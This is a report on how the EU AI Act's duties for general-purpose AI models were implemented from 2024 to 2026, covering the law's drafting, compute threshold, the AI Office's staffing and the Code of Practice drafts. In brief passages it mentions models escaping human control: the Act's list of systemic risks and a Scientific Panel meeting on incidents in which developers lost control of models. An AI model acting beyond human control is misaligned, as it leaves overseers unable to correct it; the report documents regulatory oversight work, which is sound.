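# Implementing the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models, 2024 to 2026

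## What the 2024 law required of general-purpose AI models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. Most of the Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and sets stricter duties for more dangerous uses. Chapter V instead covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Its duties apply to the companies that develop these models, regardless of how customers use them.

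The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models has only six articles, 51 to 56, which set out which models are covered, what their developers must do, and how a code of practice should supply the remaining detail. Between 2024 and 2026, officials, independent experts and AI companies had to turn these articles into practical rules.

### How the chapter entered the law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation, which the elected European Parliament and the Council, representing national governments, can amend and must both approve. The Commission's AI proposal, published in April 2021, sorted AI by use into unacceptable, high and limited risk. This scheme had no obvious place for a language model, which has no single purpose, and the proposal contained no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law's timetable,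 attributes the law's chapter on them to later changes by the Council and the Parliament. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, connects the addition with the rapid spread of generative AI.

EU governments announced their common position on 6 December 2022 in the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so the governments had negotiated their text before the chatbot made such models a public issue. According to SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the position extended certain requirements for high-risk AI systems to general-purpose systems. The Commission would specify how those requirements applied in a separate implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation, after a consultation and an impact assessment. The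 Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties for the developers of "foundation models", then a common name for large models trained on broad data.

In November 2023, near the end of negotiations between the EU institutions, France, Germany and Italy opposed statutory rules for foundation models in a joint paper. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, as Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023) reported. The codes would initially carry no sanctions, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported that developers would publish technical data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European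 body would draw up guidelines.

The three governments argued that "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", according to the Reuters report quoted by TechInformed. On this view, the law should regulate products, because a model does nothing until someone builds it into one. The French and German governments also had national developers to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

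A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model cannot see the training data or repeat the developer's tests, so it needs the developer's help to meet its own legal duties. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from when experts were drafting the code, gives this as a main reason for the rules for general-purpose models. Some dangers also come with the model itself. If a model can help a novice design a pathogen, it can do so through almost any product that contains it.

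Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) described as a "marathon". France, Germany and Italy lost on the main point, because the final Act imposes binding duties on model developers, enforced by fines. They had more success on how developers would comply. A code of practice became the ordinary way to show compliance, and the documentation duty resembles the data sheets in their paper. The Parliament approved the text in March 2024, and the EU published it on 12 July.

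### Which models and which companies

Article 3 of the law, archived in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that has "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many downstream systems or applications. The articles give no measure for "significant" or "competently", but recital 98 gives a rough one. Recitals are numbered explanations that precede the articles and guide their interpretation without creating duties of their own. According to the European Commission's summary of recital 98, a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Self-supervision means that the model learns by predicting parts of its own training data, such as the next word of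 a text. A billion parameters was a low threshold by 2024, when an ordinary laptop could run a model of that size, so the definition covers many more models than those behind the well-known chatbots.

A model is also distinct from the AI system built around it. It needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 97*, the passage on definitions. ChatGPT is an AI system and the GPT models inside it are general-purpose AI models, so OpenAI is subject to the rules for both.

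The *provider* is the company or body that develops a model, or commissions someone else to do so, and puts it on the market under its own brand, even if the model is free. A company based outside the EU, such as an American or Chinese one, has the same duties as a European company when it offers a model in the EU. Under Article 54, it must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union before doing so. A company that modifies another firm's model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data), may become the provider of a new model, with duties limited to what it changed. The Act does not define how much modification makes a company a new provider, which the European Commission called "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications".

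*Placing on the market* means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A developer can do this by offering a download, a physical copy, or access through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Selling a product that contains the developer's own model also counts. A company that uses its own model only internally is exempt from the duties if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. This exception does not cover models with systemic risk, which are "always" subject to the relevant obligations, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the recital. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market.

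*Systemic risk* has the most elaborate definition of the four. It is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this standard is relative, a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may not be two years later, and the set of models with systemic risk can change without any amendment to the law.

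*Recital 110* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, gives examples of systemic risks. They include lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and loss of control over models that do not follow human intent. The recital also lists models that copy themselves or train other models, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. It does not rank these risks or separate catastrophic ones from everyday ones, which left much to the discretion of whoever would write the code of practice.

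### Duties for every provider

Article 53 places four obligations on all providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Article 53*, current to 27 July 2026, still has the 2024 wording.

The most demanding requirement is technical documentation, which the provider must keep up to date and give to the AI Office or a national authority on request, but does not have to publish. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents: the architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and curation of the data, the computing power and time used in training, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

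Providers must give a shorter set of information to downstream companies, which build the model into their own AI systems. The information must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Providers may still protect their trade secrets.

The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, especially a rule in the 2019 copyright directive. That rule lets authors and publishers exclude their works from text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, by reserving their rights. Providers must identify and respect these reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. Article 53 does not require them to publish the policy.

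But they must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office. This is the only one of the four duties that produces a document for the general public.

Open-source developers are exempt from providing the technical documentation and the information for downstream companies if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model and the developer publishes the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use. They must still have a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Others can more easily remove such a model's safeguards after an open release, so the European Commission expects that the developer may have to assess and reduce the risks beforehand.

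### The compute threshold

Under Article 51, a model enters the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators establish with technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria it should weigh, including the model's autonomy, its access to tools and its number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

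Evaluating capabilities is slow and open to dispute, so the law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

Researchers estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple rule:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

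A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. To predict each token, the model carries out about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, which makes four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

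That is 3.6 times the threshold. With the same data, a model of 70 billion parameters comes to 6.3 × 10^24, below the threshold, and a model would reach it at about 111 billion parameters. These figures are low estimates because they count only the main training run. The European Commission's *Recital 111* counts all computation meant to enhance the model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. While the law was being drafted, the Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros.

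A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers can give notice early because they reserve computing power long in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes. A provider can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents none, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission must also ensure that an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk is public.

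Compute is useful as a legal test because it is a number that the developer knows before anyone has seen the finished model. But it measures what went into a model, while the law is meant to regulate what the model can do. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models probably exceeded the threshold already, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. A fixed threshold can therefore catch too many models and miss some that matter. The legislators foresaw this and gave the Commission power to change the figure without a new law. The European Commission's *Article 51*, also current to 27 July 2026, still gives it as 10^25.

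### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties to those of Article 53, and they are the part of the chapter that deals with safety.

Providers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from the model's development, release or use.

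When a serious incident occurs, the provider has to document it and report it to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The law sets no number of days for this report. Article 3 defines a serious incident by its result: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition refers to the malfunctioning of an AI system, although Article 55 applies to providers of models.

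The last duty is to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115* lists threats including accidental leaks, unauthorised release, theft and the circumvention of safety measures. One protection it suggests is securing the model weights, the file of trained parameters. Anyone who steals that file can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

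These obligations are serious but worded as aims. Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough, which risks a provider must examine, or how much remaining risk should stop a release. A company could interpret it broadly or narrowly and claim good faith either way.

### The timetable as enacted

The Act staggered its start.

| Date | What the 2024 text provided |
|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | Latest date for the Code of Practice to be ready |
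| 2 August 2025 | Duties of Chapter V begin for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines, begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

Developers were to have three months with a finished code before their duties began. For the first year after that, the duties would be binding, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for a breach. The two extra years for older models were generous, since developers replace their models every few months and many of the older ones would leave the market before the deadline.

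High-risk AI systems had a separate timetable, which the EU postponed in July 2026 by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### Why the law left the detail to a code

EU product law usually leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. The Act also provides for standards on general-purpose models, but none existed in 2024, and methods for testing models were changing too quickly for a process that takes years. Article 56 therefore gave the AI Office the task of organising a code of practice that providers could rely on until a standard was available.

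In Recital 116 of the AI Act, legislators said the code of practice should reflect the state of the art, help to establish a taxonomy of systemic risks and their sources, and focus on specific measures to assess and mitigate those risks. Experts can revise a code far sooner than the Parliament and the Council can amend a regulation. Relying on a code also allowed governments that disagreed in December 2023 about how strict the rules should be to agree to settle the matter later.

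The interim arrangement is still in place. The European Parliament's researchers report that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. The standards bodies had also missed their deadlines for high-risk systems twice.

Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must still comply with Articles 53 and 55 and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but they do not get the presumption of compliance that comes with following a standard. The Commission could impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, which gave developers a reason to cooperate.

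Article 56 lets the AI Office invite all providers to help draw up the code. This was an obvious weakness in the plan, because the regulated companies could influence what their duties would mean in practice and then decline to sign the code. According to the European Commission, the code did not cover definitions, the compute threshold or the conduct of enforcement, which needed other instruments.

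### Five questions about what followed

The Act set out the duties only in outline, so its effect depended on later decisions. This report uses five questions to check those decisions against the 2024 text.

1. *Did the EU keep the dates?* The four dates in the timetable are the measure.
2. *Did later decisions narrow the coverage?* The 2024 text reaches any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, and presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 FLOP.
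3. *Did they dilute the duties?* Articles 53 and 55 set the minimum, and a code or guideline can make their vague terms either demanding or empty.
4. *Did developers accept them?* Signatures on the code are one sign of this. What the companies then do, including those that refuse to sign, is better evidence.
5. *Can the regulator enforce the duties, and does it?* The AI Office needs staff and technical skill as well as legal powers, and it has to be willing to use them against some of the largest companies in the world.

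## The AI Office: setting up and staffing the regulator

The European Commission created the AI Office before the AI Act became law so that preparations could begin early. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February 2024, a few weeks before the European Parliament approved the Act. The Office supervises general-purpose models and helps national authorities apply the rest of the law.

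### A regulator inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy, rather than an independent agency. It works under DG CONNECT's annual plan. The founding decision provided no new money. DG CONNECT had to supply officials from its existing staff, and the funds for contract staff and operations came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending programme for digital technology.

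The Office must implement and enforce the Act, which includes developing tests for general-purpose models, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating possible breaches. The same decision also requires it to support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI that contributes to "the competitiveness and the economic growth of the Union", without giving either job priority.

The Office cannot fine a company on its own authority. Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts the work to the Office. Officials investigate and prepare a decision, but the Commission makes it. Its 27 members are politicians who also run EU trade policy and have promised to make European industry more competitive. The Act requires national AI authorities to act independently and impartially, yet the regulator of the most powerful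 models is part of a political executive.

There is a case for this arrangement. The Commission could start within weeks, using people who already worked on AI policy, whereas a new agency would have needed its own legislation. The Commission has enforced EU competition law in a similar way for decades, and has fined American technology companies billions of euros. It also enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest services, so it can coordinate those cases with AI cases.

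The danger is that the Commission decides whether to fine a company on the basis of trade or industrial policy. By autumn 2026 such concerns were already influencing AI policy in general. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a New York Times article, based on more than 20 interviews, which reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical damage if other countries did not follow. Fears about competitiveness had also slowed the Act's implementation. This does not prove that anyone blocked a case, but the same commissioners would decide whether to fine OpenAI.

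### Units and leadership

The Commission announced the Office's structure on 29 May 2024. Euronews (2024) described it as a restructuring of an existing unit. Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997 and previously the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, became head of the Office. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) named the heads of four of the five units: Kilian Gross for regulation, Cécile Huet for AI and robotics, Martin Bailey for AI's benefits to society, and Małgorzata Nikowska for innovation and policy coordination. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* (2026) also lists a sixth unit, for health and life science.

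Two of the Office's six units, Regulation and Compliance (A.2) and AI Safety (A.3), are mainly responsible for enforcement. The others mostly support research, encourage companies and public services to adopt AI, and coordinate policy. The Office's total staff is therefore larger than the number of people who supervise models.

The head of the AI Safety unit and the lead scientific adviser were the two posts still empty at the launch, and both were among those that most needed technical knowledge. The Commission took 18 months to find a head of safety. In December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that it had chosen Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy. By then the duties for new models had applied for more than four months.

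Finding the adviser took even longer. The Commission first looked inside the EU institutions and opened the search to outsiders when it found no one suitable, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*. Applications closed in December 2024. Five months later the post was still empty despite "dozens of applications", Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*.

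The post eventually went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* dates the appointment to August 2026, when enforcement began. The Office had therefore worked for about two years without its senior scientist, including throughout the drafting of the Code of Practice, which it convened.

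### The Board, the Panel and the Forum

The AI Act sets up three advisory bodies alongside the Office. The AI Board, which first met formally in September 2024, has one representative from each member state. It coordinates national authorities, shares expertise between them and advises the Commission. Governments can use the Board to press for action against a company, but the Board cannot order the Office to open a case. The Office acts as the Board's secretariat, organising its meetings and preparing its documents.

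Jean Carberry chairs the Board under Ireland's presidency of the Council. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Board held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026 and endorsed new rules that provide for an elected chair with a two-year term. The rules will apply from the Board's next meeting, expected in March 2027.

The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, has a more direct role in enforcement. Under Article 90 of the Act, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also send one about a model that it suspects meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier, such as a model whose provider has failed to notify the Commission. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. After informing the Board, the Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the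 model or require the provider to reduce the risk.

The Commission does not have to take any of these steps after an alert, and it can take them without one. But ignoring a reasoned warning from its own experts would be hard to defend, especially if the model later caused harm. Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint outside experts, including members of the Panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf.

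The Panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Most work in academia, and all serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. No country can have more than three members. Thirteen of the 60 come from outside the EU, among them the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, so the Panel gives the Office access to people whom it could not hire. The Commission's list of members, last updated on 5 November 2026, also included Abate, the Office's own adviser. On 9 October the Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. It also discussed AI systems that improve themselves and whether people can still monitor newer models.

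The Advisory Forum represents companies, civil society and academia. It has 174 experts, according to GRIP's *EU appoints members to AI Act scientific and advisory groups*. Standards bodies and EU agencies, such as the Agency for Fundamental Rights, have permanent seats. Its members advise on technical standards and on problems in applying the law, but they cannot issue alerts about models.

Both the Panel and the Forum started late. The Commission appointed their members on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Office therefore had no panel that could send it an alert during the first ten months in which developers had duties under the Act.

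Applications for the Forum had closed in September 2025. On 29 April 2026, 30 organisations, including Amnesty International and the European consumer association BEUC, wrote to Sioli to complain about the delay. Their letter was published by ECNL (2026), a legal centre for non-profit groups. They said that the Office had not given them enough information about the timetable despite several requests. They argued that, without the Forum, the Office and the Board settled many questions between themselves, which favoured groups with contacts and experience in Brussels. They added that a working Forum could have advised on the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to the Act. Negotiators agreed on the changes on 7 May, less than four weeks before the Commission appointed the Forum.

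At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Forum elected two co-chairs for two-year terms. Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata represents the commercial members. Laura Lázaro Cabrera represents the other members. She works for the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, one of the organisations that had signed the complaint.

### Staff and money

Published figures for the Office's staff come from the Commission, journalists and a prominent critic. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, gave an early count in an opinion article, *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Transformer followed in September 2025 with *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reported the answer that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible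 for technology, gave in June 2026 to a parliamentary question about the Office's capacity. The lowest 2026 count of the safety team comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), an article in the technology news site The Next Web written days before the unit gained its powers.

| Date | Whole AI Office | Staff working on the Act or on safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
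| May 2024 | 140 planned, about 80 of them still to recruit | | Euronews |
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 working on the Act | Voss |
| September 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | | 36 in the safety unit | Stan |
| September 2026 | | About 40 in the safety unit | Uuk, from the New York Times |

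The Office has grown steadily but more slowly than the Commission planned. It took about two years to reach the 140 people announced at its launch. Thirty-five more recruits in late 2025 would have brought it to at least 160, but in June 2026 Virkkunen gave the total as only "more than 140". The three figures for the safety unit in 2026 differ by a few people, perhaps because temporary staff or recent departures were counted differently.

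The Commission plans to expand the Office further. In November 2025 MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the Office wanted 53 more people. Their work would include a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI products under official supervision, and new powers over some AI systems, which the Digital Omnibus later gave the Office. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment notice, then invited applications for about 40 enforcement jobs in 2027. The two plans may overlap, so they may not add up to 93 new posts.

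Transformer put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. That is a small sum for an organisation that has to test the products of some of the world's richest companies.

### The British comparison

Critics often compare the Office with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 to study and test advanced AI. AISI said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff. The whole AI Office then had about half AISI's total staff. The gap is wider for staff working on advanced AI, because AISI concentrates on it while many of the Office's employees work on robotics, health or the adoption of AI by European companies.

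The AI Safety unit is the closest match for AISI's technical staff. Virkkunen said that most of its 40 or so members had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity, which means between 20 and 40 specialists. On that basis, AISI had roughly two to four times as many. Counting technical staff elsewhere in the Office would narrow the gap, but the British figure is almost a year older.

AISI also began with £100 million, about two and a half times the Office's €46.5 million. The British sum was initial funding, so the ratio is not a comparison of their annual spending.

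AISI has no law to enforce and can choose what to study, while the Office must also write guidance, handle complaints and build cases that would survive in court. The Office therefore needs lawyers and case managers as well as the scientists that AISI needs. Voss made this point in December 2024, when he said AISI had over 150 people and the EU team working on the Act had about 30.

### The charge that the Office is too small and too slow

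Voss argued that the Commission had broken its December 2023 promise of 80 additional staff for the Act's implementation by counting people across the whole Office, including those who worked on unrelated tasks. He wanted more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025, the number Virkkunen had promised for enforcing the Digital Services Act. In September 2026 eight think tanks asked for less, calling for the enforcement team to grow from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) on the Czech website AI Founders.

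Pay is one of the obstacles to recruitment. Transformer found that the Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, while leading AI companies can offer technical staff seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector. But rigid pay scales give the Commission little room to offer scarce experts more, whereas AISI can pay above ordinary British civil service rates.

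Applications take months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The Commission also hires only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance nationalities, which reduces an already small pool of specialists. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical jobs. At least two people left the Office for AISI in 2025.

The Office has still attracted good people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two hiring rounds in 2024. Early members of the safety unit included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI.

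The Commission's main reply to the charge is Virkkunen's June 2026 answer to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. After revelations about Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, Müller had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Besides the staff numbers, Virkkunen pointed to help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to the model. She also said that from August companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models.

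Stronger legal powers save some work because officials no longer depend on a company's goodwill to obtain documents, but someone still has to understand those documents.

### What the staff have to do

Signatories of the Code that develop the most capable models send the Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, so every new model gives the Office more to review. An official must judge whether the tests in the report support its conclusions, which requires knowledge of both AI and the particular danger.

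To check a report independently, the Office also needs to run its own evaluations. It must design tests, arrange secure access to the model and interpret the results. In its recruitment notice, the Office seeks specialists in four areas of risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the safety unit divided 40 people equally among these areas, each would have ten, with nobody left to manage the unit, study the security of model weights or work on other risks to health and fundamental rights. Outside experts can do some of the testing, but officials must still set their tasks and decide what the findings mean in law.

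Incidents add work that the Office cannot schedule. When a provider reports one, the Office has to establish what happened, question the provider further and decide whether other models have the same weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents to explain in the second half of 2026, so the same small group had to follow several investigations at once.

Formal proceedings require different skills, because case teams must collect evidence, keep files that a court could later examine, and answer objections from companies with large legal departments. The notice lists roles for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff to do this work, including basic tasks such as sorting incoming messages and noticing missed deadlines. The technical specialists must also join the case teams, which takes them away from reports and evaluations.

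About 40 safety specialists and the compliance unit's lawyers can question companies and probably manage a few serious cases, but they cannot routinely verify what every major developer reports about every model. Virkkunen was right that the Office has real technical expertise, but her figures do not show that it has enough staff. The Scientific Panel's 60 experts add only a little capacity, since most of them have other jobs.

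Enforcement will probably be selective and follow complaints and public incidents, as AI Founders also expects. In November 2026, three AI safety policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised a related objection in an open letter to EU leaders. As Uuk reported, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

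Voss said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The next recruits will not change that quickly. Candidates had until 8 September 2026 to express interest, and the jobs start in 2027 on one-year contracts that the European Commission can extend to six years in total. The posts also depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

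## Writing the Code of Practice, September 2024 to July 2025

The AI Office's first large task was to get the Code of Practice written. The Act gave it nine months, from 1 August 2024 to 2 May 2025, and the Office was still hiring staff for much of that time. It handed the drafting to outside experts and handled the organisation, legal advice and publication itself.

### Who took part

On 30 July 2024 the Office invited companies, researchers and other organisations to sign up for the work by 25 August. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary, held online on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included model developers, firms that build products on other companies' models, civil society groups and academics. CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements* reported that developers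 and the other participants already disagreed at that first meeting.

Participants could join one or more of four working groups. The groups were to meet online for three rounds of drafting, and members could comment in the meetings or in writing, usually within two weeks. National governments followed the work through the AI Board.

The Office also invited developers to separate workshops with the chairs in each round, starting on 23 October 2024, because they were "the main addressees of the Code", according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This made sense because the chairs needed to know whether a company could carry out a proposed test, and a company will explain its security more freely to a few experts than to a thousand people. But the other participants could not hear or answer what developers told the chairs.

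Thirteen experts led the groups. The Office chose them for their expertise, their independence (including having no financial interests in the outcome), and a balance of gender and nationality.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (human-centred AI), Alexander Peukert (copyright law) | Rishi Bommasani (AI's effects on society), Céline Castets-Renard (AI and privacy law) |
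| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald (AI in medicine and science) | Marta Ziosi (AI standards and bias), Alexander Zacherl (systems design and model testing) |
| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (deep learning) | Daniel Privitera (AI policy), Nitarshan Rajkumar (AI research and policy) |
| Governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake (technology policy, former MEP) | Markus Anderljung (AI regulation), Anka Reuel (technical AI governance) |

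Three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise before the Office announced the names, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The appointments addressed at least the second concern. Several of the appointees also worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Zacherl and Rajkumar had helped to set up the British institute that is now AISI, and Privitera was lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety.

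### Three drafts and a missed deadline

The chairs presented their first draft on 14 November 2024 and received 354 responses. They published the second on 19 December, which left them about three weeks to review the comments. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they said there had been "insufficient time to produce a more detailed proposal". They also warned that unchanged passages were not necessarily settled, since they might not have reached them yet. The draft had 21 commitments, most of them for models with systemic risk.

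Another 336 responses followed. The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, almost a month late. It contained 18 commitments, two for all developers and 16 for those whose models carry systemic risk. Participants had until 30 March to comment. The chairs then wrote the final text without publishing another draft.

The Commission published that text on 10 July 2025, 69 days after the legal deadline. Developers' duties began on 2 August, so they had 23 days to prepare instead of the three months the Act had allowed. They had already seen three drafts and could do some of the work in advance, but several provisions changed again between March and July.

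### Four provisions, draft by draft

| Provision | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that every developer in the upper tier must assess | Six, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Five, with discrimination; other rights risks on a second list | Four; discrimination moves to the second list | The same four, plus a search for other risks, including to fundamental rights | Weaker, with a partial repair |
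| Outside evaluation | Independent experts throughout a model's life | Only for some risks and under set conditions | Harder to avoid | Required, with two exemptions | Weaker than the first draft, stronger than the second |
| Copyright | Due diligence on datasets; crawling limits | Detailed checks on datasets | A question about how others collected the data | No measure on others' datasets | Weaker |
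| Performance indicators | Planned | Dozens | None | None | Abandoned |

### Discrimination and the list of systemic risks

According to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the six risks in the first draft were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, warned in its comments on the draft that some of these categories would take up a lot of effort while risks with better recent evidence received too few resources.

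In December the chairs made automated research part of loss of control, leaving five risks on the main list. They also added a second list, "additional risks for consideration", covering privacy, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and infrastructure failures. Developers had to consider these when looking for further systemic risks, but did not have to treat any of them as systemic. The chairs said that for the main list they had favoured harms that could spread fast or prove irreversible, that international reports already recognised, and that a developer could assess by studying its own model.

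In March 2025, the third draft moved discrimination from the main list of risks to the second, optional list. Google and Microsoft had both asked governments for this change, using identical wording in lobby papers that campaigners later obtained. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy based largely on the third draft by a research group that tests AI models, includes the four risks left on the main list: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

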